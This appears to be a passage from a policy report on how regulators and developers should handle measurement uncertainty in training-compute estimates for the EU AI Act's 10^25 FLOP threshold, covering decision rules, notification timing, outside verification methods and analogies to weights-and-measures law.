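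A prior can also change the probability for a single model. Because smaller models are more common, an estimate of exactly 10^25 is slightly more likely to be too high than too low. The same prior lowers the model's chance of exceeding the threshold from 50% to about 43%. ISO 14253-1 excludes such prior knowledge by design, and regulators should probably do the same when they classify individual models, because otherwise a developer's duties would depend partly on what other companies had trained.

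### Using costs to set the decision point

Another way to choose a rule is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that p is the probability that a model exceeds the threshold. If the developer notifies, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false classification. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false exemption. Notifying is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of false classification ÷ (cost of false classification + cost of false exemption)

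If a false exemption is nine times as bad as an unnecessary notification, the developer should notify when the probability that training compute exceeds the threshold is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. At 30% expanded uncertainty, the developer should therefore notify once its estimate reaches about 0.84 × 10^25 FLOP. The table gives the decision points for other ratios and uncertainties, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

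| Cost of a false exemption relative to a false classification | Notify above a probability of | 5% uncertainty | 30% uncertainty | 40% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One ninth | 90% | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.34 |

Every guard band implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. The 5% risk in ISO 14253-1 makes sense if accepting a bad part is 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one. The speeding example implies that a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go. OIML treats the choice as a business or policy decision that metrology alone cannot settle.

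For AI models, the consequences of misclassification are hard to estimate. A false classification subjects the provider to unnecessary evaluations, reports and security measures, although the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold when it assesses the provider's arguments, which should help providers whose models are only slightly above it. A false exemption lets a potentially dangerous model avoid those safeguards, and the harm could be far greater than the cost of compliance.

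However, a high cost ratio is harder to justify for models very close to the threshold. A model trained with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP is probably no more dangerous than one trained with 0.98 × 10^25, which the law deliberately exempts unless the Commission designates it. The harm from a false exemption should grow the further the model exceeds the threshold. The simple formula ignores this, so using the harm from a catastrophe in it would exaggerate the case for a wide band.

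### The case for each rule

Simple acceptance is the most predictable rule because each developer compares its estimate with the threshold, so two developers with the same estimate get the same answer. It also suits a threshold that is only a rough proxy for capability. ILAC notes that standards sometimes allow for typical measurement uncertainty when they set a limit, which makes a further guard band unnecessary. There is no sign that the EU legislators did this, but they chose a round number rather than a point where risk suddenly increases.

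The rule divides the risk fairly only if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A developer that chose the low end of every plausible assumption would shift most of the risk to the public. Laboratories therefore correct known biases first and often combine simple acceptance with a cap on uncertainty. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the UK accreditation body UKAS, calls this "constrained" simple acceptance. The Commission's 30% margin could serve as such a cap, but a loose one. If expanded uncertainty were capped at 10%, the probability of misclassifying a model would be below 5% for any estimate outside the range 0.92 to 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP.

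A guard band below the threshold is the precautionary choice. There is a good argument that developers should bear the remaining uncertainty, because they hold the records and can improve their estimates. In the EU, however, the Commission could not easily impose the full duties from 0.80 × 10^25 FLOP without a delegated act.

A developer can still adopt a lower decision point for its own purposes. The Act has no exception for honest misjudgement, so if the uncertainty is 30%, a company that treats its model as exempt at an estimated 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP accepts a 36% chance that the duties apply.

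The argument for a band above the threshold is legal certainty. According to OIML, authorities often use guarded rejection when they want clear evidence before acting against someone. In one of its examples, a laboratory tests farm animals for a banned steroid with a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if it measures 2.37 micrograms per litre or more, and a suspect result leads to a confirmation test.

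This approach works well for fines but poorly for classification. A fine for failing to notify can be very large, so the Commission should be confident that the model exceeded the threshold. Classification is meant to identify models that need scrutiny, and an upper band would exempt many of them. In the calculation based on the April 2025 counts, about eight of the 30 models above the threshold would be exempt.

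ISO 14253-1 allows both bands. Under its default rule, uncertainty counts against the party trying to prove that a part does or doesn't conform. A supplier proving conformity uses the inner limit, and a customer proving nonconformity uses the outer one. If the same rule applied to training compute, a developer would need an estimate below 0.80 × 10^25 FLOP to show that its model was exempt, and the Commission would need one above 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP to show that it was not. The outcome for a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then depend on which of them had to prove its case.

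### An intermediate zone with lighter duties

ISO 14253-1 calls the range between the two decision points the uncertainty zone, because neither party can verify its claim there. Laboratories do not have to report results in this zone as simply a pass or a fail. ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty of 30%, training compute estimates from 0.77 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP would be a conditional pass, and estimates from 1.0 to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP would be a conditional fail.

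A regulator could impose a lighter duty, such as notification alone, on developers of models just below the threshold. The developer would send its compute estimate, the uncertainty and a description of its method, but would not have to meet the other systemic-risk duties. The Commission would then see the analysis for these models without having to ask for it.

The cost-based rule supports different decision points for different duties. A notice costs little to send, so requiring one can be worthwhile even when the probability of exceeding the threshold is only 5%. The full set of duties costs much more and should apply only at a higher probability. At 30% uncertainty, a regulator might ask for a notice when estimated compute reaches 0.80 × 10^25 FLOP and apply the full duties above 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

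The zone should stop at the threshold and not extend to 1.33 × 10^25. Otherwise, developers would have only light duties for models that probably exceed the threshold, which would conflict with the Act. Based on the April 2025 counts, a zone from 0.80 to 1.0 × 10^25 would have contained about nine models, few enough for a regulator to review.

The lower edge of the zone creates a second threshold with the same measurement problem, but a mistake there would only mean an unnecessary notice or a missing one. A more serious obstacle is that the AI Act makes notification part of the process of classifying a model as having systemic risk, so a notice without the other duties would have to be voluntary or have a new legal basis.

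The guidelines already come close to a probability-based rule for models still in training. The European Commission says a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the threshold is "reasonably likely to be met". The Commission gives no percentage for "reasonably likely". A provider could read it as more than 50%, which is the same as simple acceptance if the estimate is unbiased, or as a lower figure, which would require notification even when the estimate is below the threshold.

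## Forecasting compute and deciding when to notify

Before a large training run, a developer has to forecast how many operations the run will take, and this forecast often decides its legal duties. Under the AI Act, as consolidated to 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must give notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

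Recital 112 assumes that providers can know early whether a model will meet the threshold, so the European Commission asks for an estimate before the large pre-training run. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the model's training compute for the rest of its lifecycle.

A model's life can be long, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release. The instruction to monitor compute throughout the model's life would make little sense if training after release could not push the total over the threshold. A provider might still argue that such training doesn't count, because Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment".

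### Intention under California law

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also counts planned compute, but only in its definition of a frontier developer, which includes the compute that a developer "intends to use". Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute that the model "was trained using". Read literally, the law can cover a developer from the first day of training, but the developer's model becomes a frontier model only when its training compute passes 10^26 operations.

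Intending to exceed the threshold is also different from foreseeing that one might. A developer that plans to use 0.95 × 10^26 operations does not intend to exceed it, even if it knows that it easily could. The EU wording could require a developer in the same position to notify, even before training begins, whereas California's definition applies only once the developer has started training.

Forecast errors matter less in California, because developers do not have to notify the state about their compute, and they have training records by the time the transparency report is due. The forecast mainly affects whether duties such as incident reporting apply during the run.

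### Six points at which knowledge improves

Erben and colleagues identify six points in a model's development when its developer learns more about the final compute total. They describe the uncertainty in words rather than percentages.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, maximum compute available | Very high |
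| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Substantial |
| Scaling experiments (small runs that test the design) | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Some remains |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | Low |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed and use of the chips | Direct measurement possible |
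| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute use | None, according to the study |

One proposal is for developers to notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run. By then, the developer has a high-confidence estimate of the compute it will use but has not yet spent most of it. It should also be able to give the regulator the cluster specifications, the utilisation it expects from its experiments, and the shortest and longest training times it has planned for. Notification at the end of training would be more accurate but too late for preventive oversight.

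The study is inconsistent about how early this point comes. Its table puts resource commitment between a few days and two weeks before training. The executive summary says developers typically know they will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before training, and make their final allocation decisions three to four weeks before. Erben and colleagues warn that timelines vary between organisations and that they had little public information.

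The difference affects whether the regulator hears about the model before training starts. If a developer commits its chips four weeks before the run, the two-week notification period ends two weeks before training starts. If it commits them three days before, it can notify as late as day 11 of the run. By then, a two-month run at a steady pace would have used about 18% of its compute.

Erben and colleagues also recommend further submissions when training ends and when the model is final. The Act requires only one notification, but a second submission would be useful because it would replace the forecast with a figure from records.

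### Forecast error and measurement error

The last row of the table, where Erben and colleagues write of "complete certainty", is too optimistic. Elsewhere in the study they stress that both estimation methods give only an approximation. At the end of training, the developer no longer has to forecast how much compute it will use, but it can still be wrong about how much it used.

Forecast error comes from changes of plan, such as a longer run, more data or an extra round of reinforcement learning. It shrinks during a run because less of the plan remains to change. Measurement error comes from the estimate itself, for example from a utilisation figure based on the wrong formula. It may not shrink during a run, because a wrong formula affects every day's count in the same proportion, so the error in FLOP grows with the total.

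Suppose a developer can measure its compute with a standard uncertainty of 8.6%, the figure from the earlier hardware budget for measured utilisation. It also thinks that its use of compute in the rest of the run could differ from the plan by 10%, again as a standard uncertainty. If the two errors are independent and f is the share of the run already complete, the combined uncertainty of the final total is roughly:

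√(8.6² + ((1 − f) × 10)²) %

The last column of the table shows the estimate at which the chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP reaches 10%, calculated with the formula for a band below the threshold.

| Share of run complete | Forecast uncertainty | Measurement uncertainty | Combined | Estimate with a 10% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 8.6% | 13.2% | 0.86 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 5% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 0.89 × 10^25 |
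| 90% | 1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 0.90 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.90 × 10^25 |

The developer's uncertainty falls mostly in the first half of the run. After that, waiting makes little difference, and the developer can reduce the uncertainty further only by measuring better.

The method of estimation also affects the forecast. If a developer has fixed the model's design and the number of training tokens, it can calculate the compute in advance, and slower chips will only make the run longer. If it has fixed the end date instead, faster chips will process more tokens and raise the total, so it has to predict utilisation to forecast the compute.

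### A procedure for developers

The guidelines ask for close monitoring but do not explain how to do it. A workable procedure needs five things:

1. *An initial estimate with a range.* Before committing chips, the developer estimates each training stage separately, including stages it has not yet approved but may add. It records a low, a central and a high total.
2. *An action level below the threshold.* This could be the estimate at which the chance of exceeding the threshold reaches 10%. Reaching it leads to a full check of the figures and more frequent estimates, though not automatically to a notification.
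3. *Fixed points for new estimates.* Sensible ones are the commitment of chips, the start of training, each quarter of the run and the end of each stage. The developer should also make a new estimate before it approves any extra training.
4. *A named owner.* This person needs access to the chip logs, token counts and future plans, and the authority to notify the Commission. Nobody should be able to approve more compute without the owner's new total.
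5. *A dated record.* Each entry gives the estimate, the method, the assumptions and the date on which the owner learned of any change.

The third and fourth steps matter most because adding a stage is a decision, not random variation. The 10% forecast uncertainty in the example covers changes within the planned run, so it would be a poor way to account for a new stage that raises the total by 14%.

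The dated record matters now that enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the office expects providers to have already checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria.

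### A worked example

A developer plans a 100-day run and forecasts that it will use 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. When the developer commits the chips, the forecast is just below the action level of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer does not notify.

On day 50, recorded chip time is 6% above plan, and the owner first has to find out why. If the token count is on schedule, the extra chip time probably went to restarts or idle chips, and the forecast should not change. In this case the token count is also 6% ahead, so the run has performed more operations than planned. If the rest of the run follows the original plan, the total will be about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the overrun continues, it will be 9.01 × 10^24 FLOP.

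The owner uses the higher figure because nothing suggests that the overrun will stop. That figure is above the action level for this stage, 0.89 × 10^25, and implies about a 13% chance that the training compute will exceed the threshold. If the developer compares only its central estimate with the threshold, it still does not have to notify, but the owner now updates the total every week.

On day 70, the research team proposes a reinforcement-learning stage of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, all of which counts towards the cumulative total. The company approves it and reserves the chips on day 80. The new forecast is:

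9.01 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^24 = 1.021 × 10^25 FLOP

Without the update on day 50, the developer would probably have missed this, because adding the new stage to the original plan gives only 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The overrun alone would not have reached the threshold either.

The new stage starts on day 100 and lasts 40 days. At a steady pace, the total reaches 10^25 FLOP on day 133, a week before training ends.

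### When the two weeks start

The Act does not define when something "becomes known", so the deadline in this example depends on the interpretation:

| Event that starts the two weeks | Starts on | Latest notification |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees a substantial chance of exceeding the threshold | Day 70 | Day 84 |
| It approves the new stage and commits the chips | Day 80 | Day 94 |
| The owner calculates the new total, if this happens late | Day 92 | Day 106 |
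| The recorded total reaches the threshold | Day 133 | Day 147 |

Day 70 is defensible if the guidelines' phrase "reasonably likely" can mean less than 50%. If the company approves two thirds of such proposals, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 43%. However, requiring notification of every serious proposal would produce many notices about training that never happens.

Day 80 is the best reading because the company has decided to add the new stage but has not begun it, and its central estimate is above the threshold. For an added stage, this point is also equivalent to the resource commitment that Erben and colleagues propose as the trigger.

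Starting on day 92 would reward the developer for putting off a simple addition. The guidelines refer to what a provider "can reasonably foresee", which suggests that the Commission will also consider what the developer could have worked out from information it already had. Requiring the owner to calculate the new total before the developer approves the stage avoids this problem.

By day 133, the developer has known for weeks that it would probably cross the threshold. The two-week notification period should start on that date only for a developer that could not reasonably have foreseen the crossing. Here, starting it then would allow the developer to notify a week after training had finished.

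A developer might also argue that it doesn't "know" a model exceeds the threshold until it is 95% sure. With a standard uncertainty of 8.6%, that would require an estimate of about 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 59% both on day 80 and after training ends, so on this reading the developer would never know, even with its final records.

Notifying early does not make the other obligations apply sooner. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classification, the systemic-risk obligations apply from the time the model meets the threshold. For the developer in the example, that is day 133 rather than the day it notifies. The developer submits the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*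 require for such documents.

One disadvantage of early notification is that a provider may have to argue against classification before the model exists, because the Act lets it present those arguments "with its notification". The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results for this purpose, and Erben and colleagues suggest comparisons with existing models, but both are weaker evidence than tests of a finished model. The guidelines' section on notification also has no procedure for withdrawing a notice if the developer cancels the extra stage. The Commission should add one, since developers will be more willing to notify early if they can correct a forecast later.

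### Continuous training

These dates all depend on separate training runs that someone has to approve. Erben and colleagues expect that some providers may instead update their models continuously, so compute builds up without a clear start or end. Large post-training stages already shorten the process, because a developer reusing an existing design can skip the architectural work and may need fewer experiments.

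For continuous training, they suggest that a provider notify when it commits to a training regime that it expects to exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame". They do not say how long that time-frame should be, and the choice can move the notification by months.

Suppose a released model was trained with 0.70 × 10^25 FLOP and its provider uses another 0.01 × 10^25 each week to update it. The total will reach the 10^25 threshold after 30 weeks. A provider that looks 13 weeks ahead will first forecast the crossing in week 17, and one that looks 26 weeks ahead will forecast it in week 4. If the provider looks a year ahead, it should notify immediately.

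A long time-frame gives the regulator more warning but relies on plans that the provider may change. The best compromise is probably the period for which the provider has set a budget or reserved chips, because that is the nearest equivalent to committing resources for a single run. A regulator should also set a minimum, such as six months, so that a provider cannot delay notification by approving its budget one month at a time.

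Continuous training also makes it harder to decide which total to monitor, because a provider may develop several versions from one pre-trained model and update each separately. If pre-training used 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP and two versions each add 0.06 × 10^25, each version has a total of 0.96 × 10^25, but all the training together comes to 1.02 × 10^25. Separate totals seem more sensible unless the provider later merges the versions or uses one to generate private training data for the other. The guidelines' general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training one version doesn't improve the other. However, the guidelines also treat later development as part of the same model, which could support using the combined total.

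## Checking a declared figure from outside

When a provider notifies the Commission, it calculates the declared figure from its own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. A regulator can still compare a declared figure with other evidence, but most of that evidence is less precise than good records from the provider.

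A compute figure should exist even if the provider never notified. Providers of all general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, must document the model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can ask for this technical documentation at any time.

### Two estimates from the same provider

The easiest check is to ask the provider for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the Commission can already demand the inputs. If the two estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, they would treat the gap as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance.

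That tolerance is far too loose for a 30% margin. A provider could report 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP by one method and 9 × 10^25 by the other and still pass, even though at least one estimate must be outside the margin if the two differ by more than a factor of about 1.86. The two methods tend to agree within a factor of two.

The tenfold test is better for detecting deception than for checking accuracy. A provider with poor utilisation records can honestly produce estimates that differ twofold, and a regulator should not treat that as fraud. But it should question differences far below tenfold. If each estimate has a standard uncertainty of 15%, the two should rarely differ by more than a factor of 1.55. Above that, the regulator should ask for the inputs and an explanation, and above 1.86 it should require a corrected figure.

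Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two figures from the same provider cannot detect fraudulent reporting. The regulator or a trusted third party would need direct access to the hardware to detect fraud.

### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record chip types, chip-hours, network use and power for billing and other business purposes. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. The regulator can use them in the hardware formula, but it has to assume the utilisation, and that assumption causes most of the error.

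Suppose a bill shows 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At peak speed, they would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the usual 20–60% utilisation, the total is between 0.5 and 1.5 × 10^25, so the bill alone cannot show which side of the threshold the model is on. The bill may also include work other than training the model. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but only in cooperative settings.

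Outside records are limited more by coverage than by precision. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside supplier can confirm its figure, and records from a cloud company in the same corporate group are not independent. If a developer rents from several companies, none of them has a record of the total. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad.

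They suggest a voluntary alternative, in which the provider asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This would suit a provider just below the threshold, which has the most to gain from independent confirmation.

### Energy use and benchmark scores

A regulator can also estimate training compute from electricity use, by converting electricity to chip-hours and then to operations. Suppose a data centre uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, and each chip achieves 400 trillion FLOP per second. Training with 10^25 FLOP then takes about 9.7 million kilowatt-hours. If the chips drew the same power but achieved only 300 trillion FLOP per second, the same electricity would correspond to 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP.

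Data centres already meter their electricity, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies one as the other. The energy figure in a provider's documentation may not be an independent check, because the provider may have estimated it from chip-hours. Converting it back would then give the same chip-hours.

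Benchmark scores offer a way to check declared compute without access to the provider's records. Language models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows, so Erben and colleagues suggest inferring compute from performance, for example in spot checks of models that providers declare well below the threshold. They give no error estimate for this method, but the error is probably large. Better training methods can produce the same score with less compute, and longer thinking time can raise a score without further training. A model can also score below its real ability. An unexpectedly high score is a good reason to request records, but it isn't precise enough to show whether a model used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

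### Estimating operations from physical signals

In 2026, a researcher ran two small experiments to test how accurately an observer could estimate training compute without seeing the training code. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small GPU. The estimator used measurements of power draw and memory-controller activity. It took the energy used above idle, subtracted allowances for moving data and for general overhead, and divided the rest by the energy needed per trillion operations.

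The researcher set these constants using workloads with known operation counts, which software had calculated from the matrix sizes. Of 26 training configurations, 21 kept the GPU busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 of those 21, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The mean absolute error was 4.5%, with almost no overall bias. In 59% of the splits, however, the error for at least one workload exceeded 10%.

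The second experiment ran 88 workloads, ten times each, on two V100 chips, an older data-centre GPU, joined by a fast connection. The researcher used two thirds of the workloads for calibration and the rest for testing, again with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median absolute error on held-out workloads |
|---|---|
| Simple formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% |
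| Simple formula using power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals and the running time | 10.4% |

Using power alone worked better than using the simple formula with all three signals, which is encouraging because power is easier to meter than traffic between chips. The error grew when the operator tried to mislead the estimator.

The bench had two GPUs, far fewer than the 16,384 Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Each held a complete copy of a small model and processed random tokens in a single number format. A large training run splits the model across many chips, may mix number formats, and has to recover from failures. The bench readings also came from the machine's own system software, whereas a regulator would want a meter that the operator doesn't control.

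More chips would not necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Much of the error probably arose because some workloads use more energy per operation than others. If every chip in a cluster runs the same workload, that error affects all of them in the same direction and does not average out. A regulator would also have to calibrate the estimator on the same type of hardware, using jobs with a known operation count, and would probably need the operator's help.

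### Who has to prove what

Under the default rule in ISO 14253-1, measurement uncertainty counts against the party trying to prove a claim. To show that a model exceeds the threshold, an authority therefore needs an estimate far enough above it to allow for the authority's own measurement uncertainty.

The V100 result gives an idea of how far. If errors follow a normal distribution, half of them are within 0.674 standard deviations, so a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 15.4%. For 95% confidence, the formula for a band above the threshold gives:

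10^25 ÷ (1 − 1.645 × 0.154) = 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP

This calculation treats the uncertainty as a percentage of the reading. The experiment measured error as a percentage of the true count, and using that definition would lower the figure to about 1.25 × 10^25. The table uses the stricter version and takes the other two uncertainties from the earlier hardware budget.

| Evidence | Standard uncertainty | Reading needed to show exceedance |
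|---|---|---|
| Provider's records with measured utilisation | 8.6% | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Power-based estimate, if as accurate as on the V100 bench | 15.4% | 1.34 × 10^25 |
| Chip records with assumed utilisation | 29.6% | 1.95 × 10^25 |

Under the same rule, a provider with a standard uncertainty of 8.6% can prove that its model is below the threshold only if its estimate is under about 0.88 × 10^25 FLOP. If the authority relies on power readings, neither the provider nor the authority can prove its case for a model between 0.88 and 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP. Based on the pattern of the April 2025 model counts, about 14 models would have been in that range, nine of them above the threshold.

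Suppose a provider declares 0.9 × 10^25 and the authority's power-based reading is 1.2 × 10^25. Taken alone, the reading implies an 86% chance that the model exceeds the threshold, which is short of 95%. It doesn't contradict the declaration either, because the difference is within the two estimates' combined uncertainty. Weighting the estimates by their precision gives 0.96 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. But this result holds only if the authority accepts the provider's statement of its own uncertainty, which is part of what the authority is trying to check.

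The AI Act does not adopt the ISO rule or set a confidence level. A provider that notifies must supply the information needed to demonstrate that its model meets the threshold, and it bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. If a provider has not notified, the Commission would presumably have to show that the model exceeded the threshold before fining the provider for failing to notify. This would favour providers that do not notify, even though they hold the best evidence.

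### What the EU can do when neither side can prove its case

The Commission's best option is to obtain the provider's records. If it could use them to estimate compute with an uncertainty of 8.6%, the range in which it could not prove whether a model is above or below the threshold would shrink to 0.88–1.16 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same pattern, this range would have contained about ten models, five of them above the threshold.

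*Article 91* allows the European Commission to ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to make a request. Each request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

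Those fines matter for compute estimates because the Commission may be able to prove that an answer was misleading without proving whether the model is above the threshold. For example, it could fine a provider for leaving a large reinforcement learning stage out of its reply, even if the corrected total was still uncertain. The Commission should therefore request token counts, chip-hours and measured utilisation for each stage, because a provider can defend a single total as its best judgement more easily than it can defend leaving out a stage.

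The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. An evaluation is a poor measure of the number of operations, but it can support designation based on capability. A model can also qualify through its impact on the internal market, according to a European Commission question-and-answer document. If one estimate puts a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and another at 0.95 × 10^25, testing its capabilities may be more useful than arguing over which estimate is right.

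Designation on these grounds would bring the model under the systemic-risk duties, but it would not establish that the provider had broken the duty to notify. The Commission would still need evidence about compute to penalise a breach of that duty. It would also have to assess each model separately, which is slower than applying a threshold.

Whistleblowers could help when a provider's records are false but consistent. Erben and colleagues note that EU whistleblower protection already covers reports of AI Act breaches, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a reporting tool. Someone who worked on the training run could tell the office about a stage missing from the records that no comparison of totals would reveal.

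Meters built into chips might eventually provide more direct evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Chips such as the H100 already have performance counters, but these were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone trying to evade oversight.

### Enforcement since August 2026

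The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, physical protection, outside evaluators' access and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright compliance. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

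These accounts mention no questions about training compute, though the requests themselves may have included some. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. As of early December 2026, no public case appears to have depended on a compute estimate, so nobody yet knows what evidence the Commission would accept or how it would apply the 30% margin in a dispute.

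Staffing may limit how many figures the AI Office can check. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for compute use.

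## How weights and measures law handles tolerance

Shops, utilities and packers rely on measuring instruments that are slightly inaccurate, so trade law has to specify how large an error may be, who may benefit from it and how an inspector can prove a breach. The Commission's 30% margin for training compute limits the size of the error but does little to settle who may benefit from it or how to prove a breach.

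### Maximum permissible errors

A *maximum permissible error* is the largest difference that the rules allow between an instrument's reading and the true value, in either direction. In Recommendation R 76, an international model for scales that need an operator, OIML makes the limit depend on the load. A typical shop scale might weigh up to 15 kg in steps of 5 g, which gives these limits:

| Load | First verification | In service |
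|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 kg | 2.5 g | 5 g |
| Over 2.5 kg, up to 10 kg | 5 g | 10 g |
| Over 10 kg, up to 15 kg | 7.5 g | 15 g |

The limit on a scale's error doubles once the scale is in use, which allows for wear. The United States makes a similar distinction. *Handbook 44* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rulebook for commercial measuring equipment, applies "acceptance" tolerances to new or newly repaired devices and "maintenance" tolerances, which are usually wider, to the rest.

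Two limits would also suit training compute, but the looser one would come first, because a compute estimate is most accurate when training ends, whereas a scale is most accurate when new. In the earlier forecasting example, the expanded uncertainty fell from 26% before training to 17% afterwards. The Commission could therefore keep the 30% limit for forecasts and set a limit of about 20% for final figures.

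Heat meters are a closer analogy than scales because no single sensor measures the quantity they report. A heat meter calculates the energy delivered to a building from the flow of hot water and the drop in its temperature, much as a developer calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Measuring Instruments Directive, sets separate error limits for the flow sensor, the temperature sensors and the calculator, then adds them together. For a mid-range meter at its normal maximum flow, with a temperature drop ten times the minimum in its specification, the limits are about 2.0%, 0.8% and 0.6%, or 3.4% in total.

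The same approach would work for compute. Based on the earlier budget for measured utilisation, the limits could be 2% for the number of chips, 6% for running time and 16% for utilisation. These add up to 24%, which allows for every error going the same way. If the errors are independent, the combined figure is 17%. Separate limits would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check chip-hours against a cloud bill without redoing the whole calculation.

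### How accurate the inspector has to be

An inspector needs test weights that are more accurate than the scale being checked. Under R 76, the error of a test weight may be at most a third of the scale's permissible error. To test the shop scale with 10 kg at first verification, the inspector needs weights accurate to about 1.7 g.

OIML (2017) applies the same idea to the whole test in its guide G 19. The expanded uncertainty should usually be no more than a third or a fifth of the permissible error. If the uncertainty is small enough, the inspector can compare the result directly with the limit, which is simple acceptance, here called "shared risk". If the uncertainty is too large, the instrument fails the test, and someone has to find a better method or justify a wider limit.

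For a tolerance of 30%, an auditor would therefore need an expanded uncertainty of at most 10%, or 6% under the stricter ratio. The table applies the one-third ratio to the kinds of evidence in earlier sections. The figure for the architecture-based estimate assumes a standard uncertainty of 5%.

| Evidence | Expanded uncertainty | Tightest tolerance it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based estimate with good token records | 10% | 30% |
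| Chip records with measured utilisation | 17% | 52% |
| Power-based estimate, if as accurate as on the V100 bench | 31% | 92% |
| Chip records with assumed utilisation | 59% | 178% |

Only the architecture-based estimate is accurate enough, and it depends on token counts from the provider. A 20% limit for final figures would need an audit accurate to within 7%, which auditors could not achieve today. OIML warns that rule-makers sometimes overlook that the lowest uncertainty a test can achieve limits how small the tolerance can be.

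NIST lets inspectors use less accurate reference equipment if its uncertainty is no more than two thirds of the normal tolerance. The tolerance then becomes two thirds of its normal value plus that uncertainty. If an auditor checked a 30% margin using records with an uncertainty of 17%, the provider would pass if its figure was within 20 + 17 = 37% of the auditor's. A power-based estimate would not qualify, because its 31% uncertainty is above the 20% cap. This rule could work for compute now, whereas a strict one-third ratio would rule out most audits.

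### The ban on exploiting the tolerance

Limiting only the size of each meter's error leaves a loophole. If water meters may be wrong by up to 2%, a water company could overcharge every customer by installing only meters that read 1.9% too high, all of which would pass.

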